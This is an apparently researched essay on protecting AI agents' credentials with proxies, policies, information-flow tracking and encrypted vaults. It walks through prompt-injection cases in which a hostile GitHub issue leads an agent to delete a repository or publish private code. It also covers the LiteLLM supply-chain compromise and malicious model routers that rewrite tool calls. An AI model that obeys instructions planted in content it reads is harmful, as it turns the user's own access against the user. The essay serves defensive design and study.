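A manipulated agent with valid access is a confused deputy, like the gateway in the consent-screen attack. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

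Tymshare's customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the operating system let it write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did. It had authority from both the company and the customer, and no way to specify which one it was using.

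Suppose the GitHub token in the earlier example can delete repositories as well as write issues. The token is in a vault, and the proxy attaches it to any request for `api.github.com`. While looking for duplicates of the login bug, the agent reads an issue in which a stranger claims that the maintainers want the repository removed. The model believes this and runs:

```
curl -X DELETE "$GITHUB_API/repos/acme/shop" \
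  -H "Authorization: Bearer $GH_TOKEN"
```

The variable contains only a placeholder. The proxy recognises the agent's session, checks that the host is allowed and inserts the real token. GitHub checks that the token permits deletion, then deletes the repository. Every check worked as designed, and the attacker never had the token.

Keeping the token from the attacker still helps. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats misuse by an authorized agent and theft of a token as separate threats, which call for different responses. Someone who steals the token can use it without the agent. An attacker who can only steer the agent loses access when the developer stops it, and the proxy can log every request. But neither stopping the agent nor revoking the token undoes damage already done to the repository.

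Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and customers would supply capabilities for their own output files. A customer without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. For the agent, the closest equivalent is a tool that can only create issues in `acme/shop`.

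Agents are harder to protect than the compiler. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on its prompt, that hostile requests are hidden in ordinary content, and that authority may pass through several people and programs. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox. One email asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

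### Data leaving through an allowed service

Host binding restricts where the credential goes, but the agent can still put other data in its requests to the same host. In May 2025, Invariant Labs demonstrated this with GitHub's MCP server. A user asked an agent to look at the open issues in a public repository. A hostile issue there caused the agent to read the user's private repositories and publish some of their contents in a pull request on the public one, which the attacker could read in a web browser without a token.

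A proxy would not have prevented this leak, because the agent used the right host and the user's own access. In the attack on Claude Cowork, by contrast, the agent uploaded files to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. A proxy that overwrites the agent's `Authorization` header and removes any credential elsewhere in the request would have sent those files to the user's account.

Anthropic's fix is similar. According to InfoQ (2026), a proxy in Cowork's virtual machine now accepts only the session token issued to that machine. InfoQ adds that, more generally, allowing a domain allows every function the agent can reach through it. In *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, Willison (2026) notes that the stolen files went to `/v1/files`. If the agent didn't need to upload files, a rule on the path could have blocked that address without cutting off the agent's access to its model.

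### Scopes, separate identities and request rules

A narrow scope is the simplest protection against misuse because the service enforces it. If the token could only write issues in `acme/shop`, GitHub would refuse a deletion request even if the proxy forwarded it. But developers tend to give agents more access as the agents become more useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says the company would have refused a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine.

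Kenney and colleagues recommend separate identities for reading and writing. A proxy could hold one GitHub token that reads a company's private repositories and another that writes issues in a public one. Separate tokens prevent an agent from copying private code into a public issue only if a session that can read private data can't also publish.

The proxy can also check the method, path and contents of each request before it adds the token. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that checks these in turn, along with the request's size and headers, and rejects any `Authorization` header the agent supplies. In the paper's tests, prompts that asked for an API key exposed it in every run when the agent held the key and in none when the broker did. Attempts to provoke requests to forbidden hosts and paths failed even in the systems without the broker, so the experiment provides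 no evidence that the broker's rules reduce misuse.

Limiting which tools an agent can use does not control how it uses them, though many developers assume it does. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the source code of three frameworks for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose the available tools, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. In a demonstration with LangChain, a call that changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's went through. Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, blocked the same call because the account was not on the operator's list.

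The model must not be able to edit that list, directly or indirectly, or an injected instruction could make it add the attacker's account. The checking code also has to handle unusual values. An early version of ScopeGate compared each payment with a maximum amount but let through `NaN` ("not a number"), because `NaN` never counts as greater than the maximum.

The proxy can hold destructive actions until a person approves them. Kenney and colleagues would also require approval for money transfers, external publication, bulk exports and changes to privileges. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a protocol in which the agent never gets reusable authority over a secret and each authorization covers a single operation. Authorizing each operation separately limits what a hijacked agent can do, but frequent requests can wear down the approver, as with CB4A's approval tiers.

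### A policy and three requests

The following policy is for an agent that reports bugs in `acme/shop`. The syntax is invented, but a TLS-terminating proxy could enforce every line:

```
host: api.github.com
credential: github-issues-token
rules:
  - allow: GET /repos/acme/shop/issues
  - allow: POST /repos/acme/shop/issues
    title: text, at most 200 characters
    body: text, at most 5000 characters
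    limit: 5 requests per hour
  - ask_owner: PATCH /repos/acme/shop/issues/*
otherwise: deny
```

The agent can list issues and open a few new ones, but it needs the owner's approval to edit one. Suppose that `acme/shop` is public and that the sandbox also contains the source code of a private project. The agent sends three requests:

| Request | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `POST /repos/acme/shop/issues` with a report about the login page | Allow | GitHub opens the issue |
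| `DELETE /repos/acme/shop` | Deny | The proxy returns 403 and never adds the token |
| `POST /repos/acme/shop/issues` with 4,000 characters of the private source code | Allow | Anyone can read the code |

The third request has the right method, path and format, and a legitimate bug report might also contain code. The limits only slow the leak, since five issues an hour can carry up to 26,000 characters, including the titles. The developer could remove the private project from the sandbox or require manual approval for each new issue. A narrower token would not help, because it would still need permission to open issues.

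Rules on method and path are also less useful for some services. GitHub's GraphQL interface, for example, accepts both reads and writes as `POST` requests to the same path, so the proxy would have to interpret the body to tell them apart. This policy avoids the problem by refusing all requests to that path.

### Tracking where data came from

To stop the third request, a system has to know that the text came from a private project. A proxy usually can't find this out from the request, which contains the text but not its history. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks that history inside the agent's own software. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

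1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in restricted Python. It never sees the untrusted content.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from an untrusted text, such as an email address, a quarantined model extracts it. This model can't call tools.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
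5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

A stranger's issue could not add a deletion to the plan, because the privileged model would write the plan without reading the issue. The issue could still influence a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong email address. The labels are meant to catch this. In the third request, the issue's text would be labeled as readable only by company employees, so a policy could block it from being posted in a public repository.

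CaMeL suits an agent that calls well-defined tools. Coding agents are harder to protect this way because they run arbitrary shell commands, and CaMeL's interpreter can't track how a command combines its inputs. A cautious policy would have to treat the output as if it contained every private file the command could read, so it would block many harmless actions.

Strict labels already block a lot of useful work. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection:

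| Model and setting | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, policies off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| GPT-5.2, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| MiMo-v2.5, policies on | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

The attack counts cover only runs that finished. Even with the policies off, fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded, so the policies stopped few more attacks while nearly halving the number of completed tasks. Separating planning from reading probably explains much of the low success rate, but the reruns didn't include an ordinary agent for comparison, and the models may have resisted some attacks themselves. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) found a similar reduction in completed tasks on AgentDojo, where agents completed 33.2% under a strict information-flow policy and 62.5% under a looser one based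 on where data came from.

*The LLMbda Calculus* also tests its own agent, Randori, which can approve particular uses of untrusted data while it is still planning. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't distinguish a genuine payment instruction from a forged one in the same file, so the only way to block the attack is to refuse the task.

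CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent delegates work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026) built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A hostile instruction in a database reached the first two agents as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the data to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately. On their benchmark, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the separate channels.

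### Benchmarks with a check in place

Kenney and colleagues did not run a prompt injection benchmark. They say that running one on a vault would be the most valuable extension of their work, because it would measure the remaining risk, which they could only estimate. Several benchmarks from 2026 come close by testing the policy check that a gateway applies before it would add a credential.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway with a policy engine and a credential broker, but the AgentDojo test used only the policy engine. The engine allowed payments only to known recipients. In the banking tasks, it blocked all seven calls that the two models made on an attacker's behalf. No attack had succeeded without the gateway either, so the test could not show a reduction in successful attacks. The rule also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of tasks completed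 when there was no attack fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala acknowledges that when an injection acts with the user's own authority, only the policy limits the damage.

*APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a much larger comparison. In a public contest with a $6,500 prize pool, people tried to talk a simulated bank's agent into making forbidden payments. Uchibeke replayed their 4,371 attacks on 14 models, with and without a payment check made by Uchibeke's employer. At the three contest levels where the policy allowed some recipients and not others, forbidden payments went through in 140 of 76,842 runs without the check and in none of 69,297 runs with it.

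The check still let 25,370 payments through, so it didn't achieve this by blocking most of them. Uchibeke notes that a permitted payment isn't necessarily legitimate, so some of those may resemble the third request in the example policy. The contestants also wrote to the agent directly, rather than hiding instructions in content that it reads for someone else.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call into the agent's run after the first legitimate call, as if the attacker fully controlled the model, so the results don't depend on how well the model resists. Without the policy layer, 90% of attempts to send data out by email succeeded, as did all attempts by web page or direct message, but with the layer in place none succeeded. These results are closer to what a gateway's operator needs to know than a measure of the model's resistance would be, though they apply only to the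 policies and attacks tested.

Errors in test software can also distort such results. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) re-examined a 62.8% attack success rate for a small Llama model and found that it fell to zero after fixes to the test software, which had failed to deliver some attacks and scored others wrongly.

None of these benchmarks tests a complete credential-injection proxy. This matters less for misuse than for theft, because adding a token to an approved request doesn't change which requests the policy approves. A bigger limitation is that the researchers wrote their policies for a known set of tasks, while a company has to write rules for work it can't fully predict.

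## When the proxy itself fails or is compromised

Suppose a company has 200 employees, each with an agent that uses four credentials. If each agent holds its own credentials, an attacker who takes over one agent gets four, compared with 800 for an attacker who takes over a gateway that holds them all. If the gateway terminates TLS, the attacker can also read everything the agents send and receive through it, such as source code and customer records.

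The gateway can still be the better choice if it is harder to break into than an agent. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of a theft in a given year, and the gateway has a 0.5% chance:

| | Agents hold the credentials | Gateway holds the credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials lost in one theft | 4 | 800 |
| Chance of at least one theft in a year | 98% | 0.5% |
| Average number of credentials lost per year | 16 | 4 |

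These percentages are invented, but the break-even point does not depend on the size of the company. Suppose N agents hold k credentials each, and let p be the yearly chance of a theft from any one agent and q the yearly chance of a theft from the gateway. The average yearly loss is then Nkp credentials if the agents hold them and Nkq if the gateway does. The two are equal when q = p, so the gateway reduces the average loss whenever it is safer than a single agent.

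The average doesn't reflect how much more severe a large theft is than a small one. A developer can replace four credentials in an afternoon, but replacing 800 while an attacker is using them could stop work across the company. The 98% figure also depends on thefts from different agents being independent, but agents that run the same software can all fail at once, and so can gateways at different companies.

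### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that lets programs reach many model providers through one address and holds a key for each provider. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions (1.82.7 and 1.82.8) on PyPI, the public registry for Python software.

In Dholakia and Jaff (2026), *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, who investigated the attack, trace it to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their automated build system. Attackers had already compromised Trivy, and the build system fetched it without pinning it to a specific version. The scanner shared an environment with the release process, where the publishing credentials were static secrets in environment variables, so the attackers could copy them and upload packages directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) and Datadog's *LiteLLM and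 Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also link the attack to Trivy. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* is therefore almost certainly wrong to attribute the attack to dependency confusion, which means tricking an installer into fetching a public package in place of a private one with the same name.

The accounts also differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, which would end at 11:19. But according to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack only at 11:48, when a bug in the malware crashed one of their machines. PyPI, which imposed the quarantine, puts the exposure at 2 hours and 32 minutes. That figure fits the other evidence much better, including LiteLLM's own advice that anyone who installed or upgraded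 the package before 16:00 UTC should check for the malicious versions.

The malware collected environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens (which give access to a cluster of machines), database passwords and shell history. It encrypted them and sent them to `models.litellm.cloud`, a domain the attackers had registered to look like LiteLLM's. It also tried to spread to other machines in a Kubernetes cluster and installed a program that checked for further instructions. According to Datadog, the code in version 1.82.7 ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy module. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the malware could steal secrets even if no program used LiteLLM.

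PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. The number of victims is probably lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Hartman estimates more than 300 GB of stolen credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities for the whole campaign, which also hit Trivy and other projects. Neither PyPI nor LiteLLM's maintainers give such a figure, so the download count is the better guide to LiteLLM's share.

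Customers who ran the official Docker image of the LiteLLM gateway were unaffected, because that image uses fixed versions of its dependencies. Many of the affected machines may therefore have used LiteLLM as a library rather than as a gateway. But a gateway installed from a malicious version would have exposed all the provider keys in its environment variables at once.

LiteLLM's maintainers replaced the stolen credentials, separated the stages of their build system and began moving to short-lived publishing tokens. They also decided to wait before adopting new versions of third-party software. PyPI recommends such a delay and gives three days as an example, which would have been long enough to avoid both malicious versions. The delay should not apply to urgent security fixes.

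### Flaws that send keys to the wrong host

An attacker can steal a gateway's keys without replacing its software if an ordinary user can make the gateway send them elsewhere. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) describes one such vulnerability in LiteLLM, CVE-2026-84377. Any logged-in user could redirect a request meant for a model provider to a server of their choice, and LiteLLM would attach the provider's key. Fly.io had added host binding to its own proxy in 2023 to prevent this attack.

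LiteLLM had tried to block dangerous settings in users' requests with a list of forbidden fields, but the list was incomplete and LiteLLM did not check nested fields. A list of permitted fields would be safer, because the gateway would reject any field its developers had overlooked. The maintainers released fixes for nine release series in August 2026.

The software vendor Airia describes a similar flaw from 2024, in which LiteLLM let the caller set the destination through the `api_base` parameter and forwarded the request there with the API key. The two flaws suggest that the gateway should take the destination only from the administrator's settings.

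Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* reports three other vulnerabilities that together let a user with few privileges become an administrator and run code on the server. For example, LiteLLM saved the permissions a user requested for a new key without checking whether the user was entitled to them. Obsidian also showed that an attacker who controlled the gateway could insert tool calls into the replies Claude Code receives. Airia counts 14 published vulnerabilities in LiteLLM since April 2024. The count partly reflects how many researchers examine a popular program, so it doesn't show that less popular gateways are safer.

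### Routers that strangers run

A model router does much the same job as LiteLLM, but an outside company or individual often runs it. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) lists reasons developers use routers, including lower costs, simpler key management and a backup when one provider fails. Some developers also want access from regions where a provider restricts its service. To use a router, a developer only has to change the base URL and use a key the router's operator supplies.

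The router can then read the agent's whole context window and change the model's replies, including tool calls. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) was the first systematic study of malicious routers. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley, they ran a coding agent through each router in a sandbox, carried out every tool call that came back and watched for malicious effects. They also planted credentials in the traffic and monitored whether anyone later used them.

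| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted malicious code into tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used planted AWS credentials | 0 | 17 |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted private key | 0 | 1 |

These are minimum counts. One router behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and another altered tool calls only in Rust or Go projects where the agent ran commands without approval. Others may have had triggers the tests never set off. A router that copied a credential without using it would also have gone undetected.

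The sample does not represent all routers. Most of those tested came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the free ones mostly used two open-source templates. Liu and colleagues did not test company gateways or invitation-only services. The 2% rate of malicious code is therefore weak evidence about large commercial routers, although the paid router in the table shows that paying for a router does not guarantee it is safe.

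Requests can also pass through several routers, and the developer sees only the first. To study this, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays, and other operators began sending customers' traffic through them. The relays handled 440 OpenAI Codex sessions and exposed 99 different credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval, so a malicious relay could have replaced a command with its own.

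A credential-injection proxy would have protected service tokens in this traffic, because the routers would have seen only placeholders, but the routers could still have altered the agent's tool calls. In the GitHub example, a router could replace the report about the login page with a request to delete `acme/shop`, and the proxy would add the token if its policy allowed deletions.

A gateway the company runs itself can read and alter traffic in the same way, but the company chooses the software, decides who administers it and can inspect the logs. With a stranger's router, the developer depends on the honesty and skill of its operator and of every operator further along the route.

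Checks on the developer's machine offer limited protection. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that blocked shell commands from fetching files from unlisted sites or installing unlisted packages. Crosley reports that the rule stopped every ordinary attack in a synthetic test and blocked 1% of harmless commands. It failed every time the attacker put the malicious file on an allowed site. Model providers could sign their tool calls so that a client could detect changes, though signatures would not stop a router from copying secrets. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

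*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a router whose operator can't read the traffic passing through it. The part that handles requests runs in an enclave, an area of the processor isolated from the rest of the machine. Before sending a request, the client checks a cryptographic fingerprint of the enclave's code. The design blocked all four kinds of attack in the paper's tests, but it assumes that the hardware is sound and doesn't cover attacks that infer data from the hardware's physical behaviour. AEGIS also doesn't protect the operator's provider keys from someone who breaks into the host, because the operator's ordinary software still supplies those keys to the enclave.

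### Encrypting the vault

A gateway can encrypt the tokens in its database, but this helps little if an attacker who takes over the gateway also gets the key. Posta describes how agentgateway's commercial version addresses this with envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys:

1. The gateway generates a new random key, called the data key, and encrypts the token with it.
2. It encrypts the data key with a master key.
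3. It stores the encrypted token and the encrypted data key together.

A program has to decrypt the data key before it can read the token. The master key is used only to encrypt and decrypt short data keys, so it can stay in a separate system such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which performs those operations without releasing the master key.

In Posta's design, a component called the controller stores and decrypts the tokens, and the proxy adds them to requests. Someone who steals only a copy of the database can't read any tokens. What an attacker gains by taking over the controller depends on who can use the master key. In the example with 800 credentials:

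| Location and control of the master key | What the attacker can read |
|---|---|
| In the same cluster as the controller | All 800, even after losing access to the controller |
| In KMS, which the controller can use at any time | All 800, but only through logged requests that the company can cut off |
| In KMS, with a separate broker approving each decryption | Tokens for requests that users make while the attacker is present |

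In the third arrangement, when Alice's agent calls GitHub, the proxy sends the controller Alice's login token and a signed proof that a request is in progress. The proof works only once and expires after about 30 seconds. The controller passes both to the broker, which checks them and asks KMS for a grant, a temporary permission to decrypt. The grant covers only records labeled for Alice and GitHub. The controller uses the grant to recover the data key and then Alice's GitHub token, and the broker withdraws the grant.

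The broker has no access to the database, so an attacker who compromises only the broker can't read any tokens. An attacker who compromises only the controller can't create a grant, and a grant for Alice does not work on Bob's record. KMS permissions alone could not enforce this rule, because KMS can identify the controller but not the user behind a request.

Posta correctly concludes that a compromised controller can no longer decrypt the whole database, but the controller still handles each token in readable form while it serves a request. An attacker who went unnoticed for a week could collect tokens from everyone whose agent made calls that week. The proxy is also a weak point, since it handles tokens in readable form and signs the proofs the broker relies on. If an attacker takes over both the controller and the broker, the protection is no better than in the second arrangement.

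The broker also adds delay, code and another component to protect. Posta thinks the second arrangement is enough for companies that are satisfied with detecting a theft and stopping it. In October 2026, Posta added that KMS grants stop working well at larger scales and proposed a variant.

### Limiting and detecting a theft

The program that handles decrypted credentials needs to contact only a few other systems, so its operator can block all other connections. Hartman recommends this for CB4A, along with removing the command shell from the program's environment. Blocking those other connections would have stopped the LiteLLM malware from sending data to the attackers' domain.

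Blocking the attackers' server at the gateway would not necessarily have stopped the malware in Trivy. According to Datadog, if the malware couldn't reach that server and found a usable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. A gateway that has to reach GitHub can't block it entirely, but it can restrict which requests go there.

The Trivy malware also copied secrets from the memory of the process running the build. Hartman therefore requires CB4A's credential delivery point to fetch a credential when it needs one and erase it from memory immediately after use. This leaves fewer credentials in memory for an intruder to find, but an intruder who stays can still copy each one as it arrives. Docker's proxy keeps credentials in memory to save time, which Hartman's requirement forbids.

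Decoy credentials help to detect a theft. They look real, but no legitimate program uses them, so any attempt to use one is a strong sign of an intruder. The planted AWS credentials in the router study worked this way. An operator who adds eight decoys to a vault of 800 credentials has this chance of catching a thief who reads entries at random:

| Entries the thief reads | Chance that at least one is a decoy |
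|---|---|
| 4 | 4% |
| 100 | 65% |
| All 808 | 100% |

Decoys are therefore good at revealing a bulk theft but poor at revealing a theft of one user's tokens. The master key's location affects how soon the operator learns of a theft. If the gateway has to call KMS for each decryption, KMS logs the attempt to read a decoy. If the thief has the master key, they can decrypt everything on their own machine, and the operator finds out only when the thief tries a decoy at the outside service.

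Logs can reveal other misuse, but a TLS-terminating proxy that logged complete requests would save the real credential with every call. In Hartman's design, each log entry instead contains the agent's identity, a hash of its request, the decision, the permitted scope and the name of the service, and the operator keeps the log where neither the policy decision point nor the credential delivery point can change past entries. The operator can then compare the log with the service's own records. If GitHub's records include a call missing from the gateway's log, someone may be using the token outside the gateway.

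### Outages and delay

When one of its safeguards stops working, a gateway can either fail closed, refusing requests, or fail open, letting them through. If the vault is unavailable, the gateway can fail open only by using a saved copy of the credential. If the policy service or the log is unavailable, failing open means sending authenticated requests without checking or recording them. An attacker could then disable the log before misusing a token, which is a good reason to fail closed.

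The cost is more downtime. If a request needs n components, each works a fraction a of the time, and their failures are independent, the gateway is available for this fraction of the time:

A = aⁿ

If the proxy, policy service, vault and log are each available 99.9% of the time, each is down for about 9 hours a year. A gateway that needs all four is available only 99.6% of the time, or down for about 35 hours a year. Running spare copies of each component reduces downtime, but every copy of the vault must also be protected.

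During an outage, developers may be tempted to paste keys back into their agents' environments. Hartman provides an emergency procedure as an alternative. Two people together can bypass the policy check, for 30 minutes by default. The log still records every action, and the company has to review the incident afterwards. This procedure doesn't help if the vault or the log has failed. If SPIRE fails, new agents can't start sessions, but agents that already have an identity can continue until it expires.

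Delay is a smaller problem, judging by the available measurement. Xie and colleagues found that AEGIS adds about 6 milliseconds to each request, even though it handles the traffic inside an enclave. An agent that made 200 calls would lose 1.2 seconds. The 6-millisecond figure is for a model router and covers only the relay, so a proxy on a distant machine would also add network time. If the gateway also made a policy decision for each call, and met CB4A's target of 10 milliseconds, the total for 200 calls would rise to at most 3.2 seconds. Posta's broker would add more delay, because each decryption requires calls to the broker and to KMS, but Posta gives no measurement. Waiting for a person's approval would take far longer than any of these delays.
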